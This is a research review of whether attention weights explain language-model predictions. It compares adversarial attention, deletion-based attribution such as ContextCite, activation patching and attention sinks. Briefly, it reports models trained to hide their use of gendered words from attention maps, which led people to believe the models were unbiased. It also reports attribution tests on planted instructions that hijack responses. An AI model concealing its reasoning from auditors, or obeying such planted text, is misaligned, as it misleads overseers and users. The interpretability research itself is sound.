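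Tutek and Šnajder tried to stop this spreading by penalizing the network when a token's vector drifted too far from the word it started as. On IMDB reviews, the penalty reduced F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1. Setting all attention weights equal after training then lowered F1 by 56.2 points, compared with 10.0 without the penalty. They argue that this greater sensitivity supports using attention as an explanation, because fewer alternative weights give the same result.

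They also found flat attention that had little to do with the task. With the default starting values for one layer, one of their two types of attention always ended up uniform, and it became selective only when they changed those values.

*SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) compares models that classify brain signals. Their attention weights stayed almost equal after training, with at least 99.8% of the maximum possible entropy. Fixing the weights at exactly equal values, in both training and testing, changed average performance by at most 0.36 points. Stretching the colour scale of a heat map could still make some patches look darker than others, but those differences would have no measurable value for the task.

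### Fixed weights in transformers

The same kind of test gives mixed results for transformers. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention weights in BERT and two related models with that head's average over many texts, so the weights no longer depended on the input. They froze the rest of the model and trained a small classifier on top. Performance fell by only 8% on average over six tasks, and hardly at all when they replaced the weights in half of the heads. However, the better models lost more, and the loss varied by task. One model labelled parts of speech as well as before, but its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31.

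Hassid and colleagues suggest that explanations based on attention may not be crucial to these models' success. The constant weights were not equal, however. In about 90% of the averaged patterns, tokens gave most of their weight to themselves or their neighbours, and the models did much worse when each token could attend only to itself. The finding is mainly a reason for caution when interpreting a single attention map, since a head may show much the same pattern for every text.

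Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained models similar to Llama whose attention weights were random and fixed from the start. These models classified Yelp reviews slightly better than a standard transformer, with 92.6% accuracy against 90.6%, and were as good at telling whether brackets balance. But they were clearly worse at predicting the next word of ordinary text. When they had to recall the value paired with a given key, from up to 30 pairs, their accuracy was 11%, against 100% for the standard transformer. Another version computed its attention weights from the input using untrained query and key matrices, and it recalled 97% of the values.

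Recalling the parameters of `apply_discount` from forty lines earlier is more like the key-value task than like rating a restaurant. A model that writes code would therefore probably meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's condition that attention be necessary. Meeting that condition makes the model's attention worth examining, but it doesn't show that attention explains the output.

### Random seeds, a simpler model and a trained adversary

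Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to judge how unusual Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were. The attention patterns stayed similar on SST but varied widely on records of patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for such patients seem less remarkable. This is a somewhat weak defence of heat maps, because a doctor would have seen a different map if training had started from other random values.

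Their best positive evidence comes from a simpler network that processes each word without its context, then averages the results using weights supplied from outside the network. If the LSTM's attention weights mark useful words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
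| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or its own. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention captures some measure of word importance that isn't specific to one model. This seems right, but a word can be useful for the task even if the LSTM didn't rely on it. The LSTM also processed the whole text before it set the weights. If it gives more weight to praise in good reviews and to complaints in bad ones, the weights already contain part of the answer.

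The adversary in the last row is Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer to their own objection. Instead of searching for new weights one review at a time, they trained a complete network to copy the original's predictions while attending differently. For each text, training minimizes:

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

Here ŷₐ and αₐ are the adversary's prediction and attention weights, and ŷᵦ and αᵦ are those of the original network. TVD is the total variation distance, which for two classes is the difference between the predicted probabilities. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of attention weights differ. A larger λ puts more weight on making the attention differ, relative to matching the original network's predictions.

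Wiegreffe and Pinter found such networks on all four tasks. These adversaries were about as accurate as the original, although their weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence from it of more than 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.69. On IMDB they could push the divergence to 0.69 and lose only 1.4 points of F1, but on Diabetes a divergence of 0.65 lowered F1 by 8.5 points. They grant that most of the results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but consider the extent of manipulability in Jain and Wallace's experiment "a considerable exaggeration".

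They put more emphasis on how badly the simple network performs with the adversary's weights. On both sets of film reviews, it did worse with those weights than with equal ones. But the adversary was trained to move away from the words that the LSTM weighted most heavily, so a poor result was to be expected. The adversary still classified the reviews well, so a network's accuracy evidently doesn't show whether its attention weights mark helpful words.

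Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training and drew few conclusions from it. An adversary that has to copy another network's mistakes as well as its correct answers may use similar patterns in the data, which restricts the search for alternative attention weights. A large difference between the original and new weights also doesn't show whether the new ones are a reasonable alternative or a misleading one.

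### Classification, comparison and translation

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only tasks that sort single texts into two classes. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention explains least on such tasks. When they trained networks with equal attention weights on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would give. On one English-German translation dataset, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 31.3 to 20.9.

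Vashishth and colleagues argue that a single-text classifier scores each word's vector against a fixed learned vector, so attention works like a gate that lets some words through more than others. In the other tasks, a word's score also depends on other text, such as a question, a second sentence or the translation so far. They conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in those tasks but not in single-text classification.

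The difference between tasks is real, but the gate argument doesn't explain why the weights should be uninformative. A gate that lets "waste" through and keeps "was" out would be quite a good explanation. The network's design also contributes a lot to the collapse on SNLI. In the basic version they describe, the classifier receives a weighted sum of vectors from one sentence, and the other sentence affects only the weights, so making the weights equal removes all information about that other sentence. Translation is a fairer test, because a network with equal weights still receives an average of the source sentence.

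They also asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, people said yes in 84% of cases. After the weights were shuffled, they said yes in only 12%, but the network was still right 84% of the time. For questions about short stories, people found the words with the most original attention relevant in 98.5% of cases, and shuffling reduced correct answers to 24%. So the original weights looked plausible for both tasks, but the network's accuracy depended much on them only for the story questions. In one review that called a film great but regretted that it wasn't out on home video, the top words were "great", "too" and "bad", which suggest opposite opinions of the film.

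The gate argument doesn't apply to transformers, because each position computes its own query from the text. In this respect, code completion is therefore more like translation than like review classification.

### Must an explanation be unique?

Suppose a review contains both "waste" and "awful", and either word alone would be enough for a negative verdict. An explanation that names either word is then sufficient. A heat map can correctly highlight "waste" as a word that was enough, but not as a word the model needed, because "awful" would have led to the same verdict without it.

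The pair "waste" and "was" is different, since "was" by itself is no reason to dislike a film. The second map gives the same output, probably because the vector at "was" contains information from other words. The second map is false as a claim about words. This doesn't make the first map false, but it does show that getting the right output is no evidence for the first map, since the second map gets it equally well.

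A trained adversary is a separate network, and two networks can reach the same predictions for different reasons, so each attention map could be faithful to its own network. Counting the adversary as a refutation requires assuming that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the model assumption and find that Wiegreffe and Pinter's test relies on it. Jain and Wallace's experiment relies instead on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Neither assumption is reliable, particularly for networks with millions of parameters.

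Alternative attention maps alone therefore don't refute faithfulness. A trained model whose own map is wrong is a stronger counterexample. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate, describes an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues that produced such models. They trained several kinds of network, including BERT, on data where gendered words such as pronouns helped to predict the answer, and penalized attention to those words. The networks still used the words, but their attention maps no longer showed this, and people who saw the maps wrongly believed that the models were unbiased. Pruthi and colleagues didn't detach the weights from the model, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection doesn't apply. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but an auditor can't be sure how someone else's model was trained.

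Bibal and colleagues also report a philosophical objection from Grimsley and colleagues that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate their link to the output from the rest of the model. Grimsley and colleagues recommend looking for other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical ones. Attention could still have a role in those, but not the kind a programmer needs when she asks which line of her file to change. Removing or replacing tokens avoids the problem because it changes the input and leaves the model intact.

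### What the defence concedes

Wiegreffe and Pinter say their adversaries should concern anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. They defend using attention only where tests support it, and they tested four English classification tasks and one type of recurrent network. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, also accept that a high weight may reflect a word's context as well as the word itself. They found that how well attention worked depended on the task and dataset, and they warn against a "one-size-fits-all stance".

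Their tests also average over whole datasets, so a model could pass all of them and still produce a misleading attention map for a single review or line of code.

Later papers don't always keep these conditions. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, wrongly describes a consensus that attention maps provide "at least *an* (if not *the*) explanation" of a model's inner workings. The phrase comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter, who used it to object to one argument, not to report a finding about attention maps in general. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses the same phrase to justify highlighting sentences in court cases, but also removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the predicted statutes change.

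## The case for measuring influence by removing or replacing tokens

Advocates of intervention hold that the real test of a text's influence is to remove it, as in the study of court cases, and that examining attention weights is optional.

Proponents argue that a programmer who asks why the model proposed `apply_discount(subtotal, rate)` usually wants to know what it would have proposed if part of her file had been different. To find out, she has to run the model on the changed file. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) also defines influence by removal, and it uses removals to learn which heads' attention weights to rely on.

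### Four kinds of intervention

Deleting tokens leaves the model and the remaining words unchanged, but it can change everything the model computes after the deletion, including its attention weights. It also shifts later tokens to earlier positions.

Replacing tokens with others can preserve the text's length and grammar. Different replacements test different things. Renaming `apply_discount` to `apply_markdown` in the function's definition tests whether the model copies the name from there, and swapping the function's two parameters tests whether it copies their order.

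Attention masking keeps the text unchanged but stops some positions from attending to others. Researchers set the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) uses this technique, under the name attention knockout, to trace how a model retrieves a fact about the subject of a sentence. Critical information about the subject can reach the last position only through attention heads.

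The masked tokens are still in the text, however, and their information can reach the output through other tokens. If an early layer has already copied the definition of `apply_discount` to an opening bracket, blocking attention to the definition in layer 9 may change nothing. A head's weights must also still add up to 1, so the blocked share goes to other tokens, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) points out. The output could change because of that extra weight rather than the missing information. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore calls for controls that block other kinds of links in the same layers.

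*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) masks whole regions of a prompt, five layers at a time, and warns that the measured effect depends on the prompt and the layers chosen.

Activation patching copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". It then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but with the vector at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the copied vector carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

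The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find, because whatever the prompts have in common stays fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare two prompts that could be paired with the Colosseum prompt. Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. If the second prompt is an Italian translation instead, patching locates the parts that represent the language and may not affect how the model recalls the fact.

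### ContextCite

Deleting tokens one at a time takes one run per token and shows only what happens when a single token is missing. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead deletes many parts of the context at once and estimates each part's separate effect statistically. These parts, called sources, are mostly sentences.

For each run, they toss a fair coin for every sentence to decide whether to keep it. They don't generate a new response, but measure the probability *f* that the model gives to its original response, or to one statement in it, when it sees only the remaining sentences. Then they fit a simple formula, called a surrogate model, to the results:

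ln(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was missing. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score, and *b* is a constant. The left-hand side maps the probability from between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale, which a sum can describe better. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many to exactly zero, so it suits cases where only a few sentences matter.

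One example is an answer about the weather in Antarctica, based on a text of 98 sentences. With only 32 random deletions, the surrogate model traced the answer mainly to two sentences. Removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, consistent with the additive formula.

Language models often seem to rely on only a few sentences of their context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if excluding it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. In news summaries and answers to factual questions, each statement had few relevant sentences, even when the context contained many. This is evidence that models don't usually draw on their whole context, but the count leaves out sentences with small effects and any sentence that another one can replace. When they used single words as sources instead, their formula for predicting the effects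 of deletions was less accurate. They suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, or that words depend on each other more than sentences do. Code might be more like the word-level case, but they didn't test it.

The ContextCite paper judged attribution methods by how far the log-probability of a statement falls when the top-scoring sentences are removed, and by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives. One of these was attention, averaged over all heads and layers and summed over each sentence's tokens. It came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did quite badly for Phi-3-mini, a smaller model. A programmer can't tell from an averaged heat map which of these cases applies to her model.

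Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that these comparisons favour ContextCite somewhat, since both tests measure the effects of deletion, which it learns to predict. They also reran the second test with Llama 3 8B on three datasets and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for ContextCite, so the linear formula predicts the effects of deletion well on ordinary texts.

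A test is fairer when the cause is known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on texts with hidden instructions that hijack the model's response. It ranked the planted text as the most influential source in 90 of 91 successful attacks of one kind on Llama-3-8B. On two much smaller sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% and 85% of cases.

ContextCite can also miss influence that passes through the model's own earlier words. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from the context, but deleting it there may hardly affect the second sentence, because the year still appears in the first. The same problem arises in code completion when the model has already written `apply_discount(` and someone asks where the next argument came from. Scoring the whole completion at once avoids this problem.

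A common complaint about removing tokens is that it takes too much computation. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show how to estimate the effect of removing each token, to within an error ε, with a number of model calls proportional to √(ln(1/ε))/ε, which does not grow with the length of the text. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the guarantee holds only if the model responds smoothly enough when tokens are partly suppressed. They checked that Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, is compatible with this assumption. But their method estimates the effect of removing a single token, which can be the wrong thing to measure.

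### When two lines carry the same information

Suppose a file contains the lines `orders = list(rows)` and `orders.append(extra)`, either of which shows that `orders` is a list. The programmer types `orders.` and the right completion is `extend(late)`. The model gives this completion a probability of 0.9 if at least one of the two lines is in the context and 0.3 if neither is. Removing either line alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each line on its own has an influence of zero. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.6.

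Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a way to divide that 0.6. Start with neither line, add them one at a time, and record how much each raises the probability. Then average over all possible orders:

- `list` line first: it adds 0.6, and the `append` line adds 0.
- `append` line first: it adds 0.6, and the `list` line adds 0.

Each of the duplicate lines averages (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3, so they get equal credit, and their values add up to the full effect of 0.6.

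This is a sensible way to share credit, but it doesn't show the effect of editing one line, which the programmer may need to know. Suppose the model needs both lines in another file, so the probability is 0.9 with both and 0.3 otherwise. The Shapley values are again 0.3 each, although editing one line has a very different effect than in the previous file.

| Change in probability | Either line is enough | Both lines are needed |
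|---|---|---|
| Remove one line | 0 | −0.6 |
| Remove both lines | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Remove both, then restore one | −0.6, then +0.6 | −0.6, then 0 |
| Shapley value of each line | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pair of cases inside a model, as OR and AND gates. Putting corrupted activations into a normal run shows which components are necessary, and it identifies both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Putting normal activations into a corrupted run shows which components are sufficient, with the opposite result for each gate, so both experiments are needed. The equivalent tests for text are deleting a line from the full file and adding it to a file that lacks its possible substitutes.

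Trinh and colleagues evaluate attribution methods by removing the top-ranked passages in one test and keeping only those passages in another. With Qwen3-32B, keeping only the passage that ContextCite ranked highest preserved 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing that passage reduced that gain by only 7%, so the remaining passages could evidently make up for most of the loss.

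ContextCite handles our two lines tolerably well. A linear formula fitted to the four probabilities, without the stretching and the penalty, would give each line a weight of 0.3. It would wrongly predict 0.75 with one line and an impossible 1.05 with both, but neither line would look irrelevant. With ten such lines, each one matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens in one out of 512 random deletions. Its weight would be 0.6/512, or about 0.001, and 32 runs would have only a 3% chance of including one that removes all ten lines. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of trouble when many sources contain the same information, and suggest holding back a few deletions to check the formula's predictions. In this example the check would probably miss the problem too, because the held-back deletions would rarely remove all ten lines.

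The Shapley value of each of the ten lines would be 0.06. *TracLLM* (2025) describes how to estimate such values by adding texts in random orders and averaging the changes. Every order starts from an empty context, so whichever of the ten lines is added first gets the credit. But each order takes about 80 runs for a file of 80 lines. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared ContextCite with an approximation to Shapley values that takes less computation, and found that ContextCite picked out more influential sentences, especially when few runs were available.

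Redundancy is therefore a good objection to deleting one token at a time, but not to intervention in general, since only an intervention can show that two lines can replace each other. The remaining difficulty is the number of combinations. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, note that a complete causal account of *n* internal components would take 2ⁿ runs, because their effects may not simply add up. The same is true of lines in a file, so in practice researchers have to guess which sets are worth removing.

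### What the model already knows

A model's training can also make part of the context redundant. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation passage stating that `df.append()` works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library. The passage supports the model's answer, but if the model learned this fact in training, deleting the passage may change nothing.

They tested the effect by further training three open models on a set of documents and then asking them cybersecurity questions with passages from those documents in the context. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages before and after this training. The two rankings agreed only weakly to moderately, scoring 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tried to use the attribution scores to identify which passages the model had learned in training, but no method did much better than chance.

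Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows its content. That requirement is reasonable for citations but less so for a measure of influence, since a passage the model could do without made no difference to the output. In practice, someone may misread a low score as a sign that the passage is irrelevant. A programmer will run into this mostly with standard libraries, because a model is unlikely to have learned her own `apply_discount` function in training.

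### Unnatural inputs

Deletion can also change the output by altering the meaning or structure of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. In code, deleting the line `def apply_discount(price, rate):` leaves the function's indented body without a header. If the model then proposes something else, the cause may be the broken file rather than the missing function.

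One reply is to replace text rather than delete it, for example by giving the function another plausible name. Another is that broken files are not so unusual in this setting, because programmers ask for completions while their code is half written. Neither reply does much to defend methods that delete half the context at random.

A more radical answer is to retrain the model on texts with gaps, so that gaps are a normal part of its input. In this test, known as ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers mask the words that an attribution method ranks highest in every text in the dataset, then train a new model on what is left. They compare it with a model trained after masking random words. If the method ranked the words well, the first model should do worse.

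Redundancy interferes with this test too. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" leaves "liked", so the retrained model can still recognize the review as positive even if the ranking was right. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore recomputed the ranking after each round of masking and retraining. Once "great" is masked, a good method should rank "liked" highly, so that the next round masks it too. They usually masked a further 10% of the words per round, so some redundancy could survive.

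They compared attention with three gradient-based methods on the recurrent networks and datasets that Jain and Wallace had used. No method was consistently best, and faithfulness depended on the model and the task. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and was rarely worth it. They also tested RoBERTa, a transformer, but left attention out of that comparison because there is no agreed way to combine its many heads into one score per word.

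Retraining solves the problem of unnatural inputs, but the new model learns to do the task without the masked words. Its performance therefore shows whether those words carried information that the task requires, not whether the original model used them for a particular prediction. The test can help researchers choose between attribution methods, but it can't explain a single completion. Retraining a large language model for every round would also be impractical.

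### Controlling how much information is left

A gentler approach is to remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores, by setting their input vectors to zero. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept in the Soft-NS test and an 80% chance of being removed in the Soft-NC test. A method does well on Soft-NS if keeping its high-scoring words preserves the model's output, and on Soft-NC if removing them disturbs the output.

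Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in these tests. Soft-NS keeps more words for methods that give higher scores overall, and keeping more words makes it easier to preserve the output. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and ranked second out of eight methods, while attention kept 17 and ranked second to last.

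To fix this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to some power, chosen so that the average equals a set target. For instance, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37, while their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, average 0.53. The order stays the same, but the test now keeps more words. Huang and Chan give every method the same target and repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95%.

The corrected tests covered two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the results are averages over five datasets. Higher values are better in both tests. Attention here means the raw weights of the last layer.

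| Test | Attention, two models | Random scores, two models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep high-scoring words | 0.493, 0.461 | 0.427, 0.365 |
| Remove high-scoring words | 0.768, 0.507 | 0.779, 0.499 |

Keeping the words with high attention preserved the output better than keeping random words, but removing them changed the output about as much as removing random words. Redundancy could explain this, because the words with the most attention may be enough to produce the output without being necessary for it. These results are averages over tasks ranging from rating films to writing biographies, so it would be rash to conclude more from them.

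The correction makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that it doesn't make the inputs natural. A text with some words replaced by zero vectors is still unlike anything the model saw in training. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above roughly 50%, and the reason is unclear.

Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways of running these tests. The model can compute new attention weights for the altered text, as it would in normal use, or keep the weights from the original run. With the weights fixed, the output changes mainly because the altered words contribute different value vectors. Comparing the two results would show how much of a word's effect comes from redirecting attention.

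### When other parts of the model compensate

A model can also compensate when researchers disable one of its parts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head stops working and then take over its job. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally raises the score of the right word by 1, disabling it would lower the score by only about 0.3, and the head would look less important than it is.

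How serious this is depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what a head normally does will get too small a number, although Heimersheim and Nanda think an effect of 0.3 is usually still visible. The programmer doesn't need a correction, because if she deletes a line and the model finds the same information elsewhere, the unchanged completion is what she would see in her editor.

Interventions inside the model can also create internal states that no real text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the natural states of a model lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives the patched state (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle,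 even though both original states are natural.

Grant and colleagues found such unnatural states with three common intervention methods. These states can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. In harmful cases, they activate pathways that ordinary text leaves unused, and those pathways may even produce the expected output for the wrong reason. In a model with 7 billion parameters, an extra training objective for the intervention kept the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy, but Grant and colleagues call this only an initial step.

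Setting activations to zero is especially risky because zero is not a special value in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to patch in activations from a similar prompt, which tends to keep the model closer to its normal states. Questions about the text can be tested by changing the text instead, which avoids this problem because the model then computes every internal state itself.

### Choosing an intervention

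For the programmer's file, different questions call for different experiments, each with its own comparison.

| Question | Intervention | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Would deleting this line change the completion? | Delete the line | Delete an unrelated line of similar length |
| Does the model copy this name or parameter order? | Replace it | Try several plausible replacements |
| Can these lines substitute for one another? | Delete them together, then restore one | Delete each line separately |
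| How much credit should each line get? | Shapley values | Effects of deleting one line and all of them |
| Does this position read the definition directly? | Mask attention between them | Mask other tokens in the same layers |
| Which part of the model handles the difference between two files? | Patch activations | Patch in the opposite direction |
| Which attribution method works best on a dataset? | Remove words at a controlled rate, or retrain a small model | Random scores |

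She can answer most of her questions just by deleting or replacing tokens, which requires access to the model's completions but not its internals. In a file of 80 lines, deleting each line in turn takes 80 runs, and deleting every pair takes another 3,160. She could avoid most of these runs by deleting whole functions first, then deleting individual lines only in the functions that made a difference. This fails when two functions contain the same information, so she should also try deleting together any functions that use the same variables.

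## The case for correcting attention weights before reading them

Deleting the lines of a file one by one to see which ones affect a suggestion is too slow for an editor that makes a new suggestion every few seconds. The model already computes attention weights when it makes the suggestion, so some researchers would rather correct attention maps than abandon them. They think the maps have done badly in tests largely because people look at the weights without the vectors that the weights multiply, and average over attention heads that have very different functions.

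### Weight times length

A head's output is the same whether it applies the output matrix W to the weighted sum or to each value vector first. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use this to write the head's output with one term per token:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) = vⱼW

Each term, aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), is what token *j* adds to the residual stream at position *i*. Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring the term's length, ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, which is the attention weight aᵢⱼ multiplied by the length of f(xⱼ).

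Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to an opening bracket and 0.1 to the word `rate` in the definition of `apply_discount`. If the vector f has length 0.05 for the bracket and 2 for `rate`, the bracket contributes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and `rate` contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A map of the weights would colour the bracket nine times as strongly as `rate`, although `rate` contributes more than four times as much as the bracket.

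Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads give a lot of weight to periods, commas and the token that separates two paragraphs, but the contributions of these tokens were generally small. For the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so its vector tended to be shorter where it got more attention. The correlation was −0.25 for periods and commas, and only −0.06 for ordinary words. Clark and colleagues had found that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions, which short vectors would explain.

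Common words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between vector length and a word's place in the frequency list was 0.75, while attention weights had almost no relation to frequency. BERT seems to reduce the influence of uninformative words by giving them shorter vectors, which a map of the weights can't show.

The correction has a limited effect on diffuse attention. In an average BERT head, the length of f typically varied by about 22% either side of its mean. If 1,000 tokens each have a weight near 0.001, multiplying those weights by factors between 0.78 and 1.22 leaves attention about as spread out as before. Some heads vary more, and in the most variable one the longest vector was 13 times the length of the shortest. But in BERT the correction mainly removed a few tokens that attract attention and contribute little.

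Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a translation model and used it to match German words with their English counterparts. Matching by vector length agreed more closely with reference alignments than matching by attention weight. This suggests that the corrected maps are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to how the model translates.

Vector length also leaves out direction. Suppose three tokens add (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 0.5) to the residual stream. The first two vectors are the longest, but they cancel out, so the head writes only (0, 0.5). Cunningham and Cirone's version of the correction accounts for direction. Both versions describe a single head, and neither traces information back through earlier layers.

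### Why the first token gets so much attention

Heads in large language models attend to the first token much as BERT's heads attend to its separator. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads that give it at least 0.8 of their attention on average. These made up 46% of the 1,024 heads in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and 78% of the 16,128 heads in the model with 405 billion. The first token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text, so it contains no information about the programmer's code.

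One head in the model Gemma 7B illustrates what such an attention sink is for. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost nothing otherwise.

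A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that should write nothing has few options besides attending to a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this for tasks in which a model should act only when a trigger token appears. A one-layer model with softmax attention can solve such a task only if it has a sink at every position without a trigger, and a deeper model needs a sink in at least one position. A model with ReLU attention can solve the task without a sink because its weights can all be zero.

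Barbero and colleagues think that sinks also stop tokens from blending together. Every layer mixes information from different positions, so after dozens of layers the vectors could become too similar to be useful. They changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much more when they removed the beginning marker, and the attention maps became smoother. So attention can be diffuse just because a sink is missing.

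Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested possible causes of attention sinks by training models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one thing at a time. In the standard model, 46.0% of heads had a sink. They added a gate to each head, a set of multipliers, computed from the current vector, that can shrink the head's output. The share of heads with a sink fell to 4.5%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, went from 10.1 to 10.0. They conclude that heads without a gate use the first token as an off switch. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) had already found no sinks in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

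Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token texts, but many in those trained on longer texts. Sun and colleagues, however, found that the maximum length hardly mattered as long as training included short stretches of text. When they trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13% or less. They infer that sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when nearby text is enough. This is compatible with the idea that sinks limit how much tokens mix, but it doesn't support the prediction that longer contexts always require more sinks.

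The sink forms at the first position almost regardless of which token is there. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues examined, early layers add enormous values to a few entries of the first token's vector, and more than 98% of the vocabulary gets such values when placed first. Before each attention layer, the model scales every vector to a standard length, which shrinks the first token's other entries to nearly zero. Its key is therefore nearly the same in every text, and many heads learn queries that match it. Periods sometimes get these enormous values too, as do newlines, which are common in code.

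Researchers still disagree about whether the enormous values cause the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes sinks as a consequence of these values. But when Sun and colleagues added an extra scaling step after each block, 44.7% of heads still had a sink even though the largest values fell from 3,818 to 520. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) may explain the conflict, since it finds that the mechanism depends on the architecture. The large values appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2 but at the same time in Llama.

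A sink can strongly affect the output even though it carries no information about the text. When Barbero and colleagues removed the beginning marker from a model that had always seen it in training, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that removing sinks completely made models worse, while weakening them moderately made models better. Sun and colleagues removed sinks without making their models worse, but those models had learned to work without sinks from the start. The marker therefore has a large influence by the deletion test, but the programmer can't edit it, and colouring it would not help her find the code that led to the suggestion.

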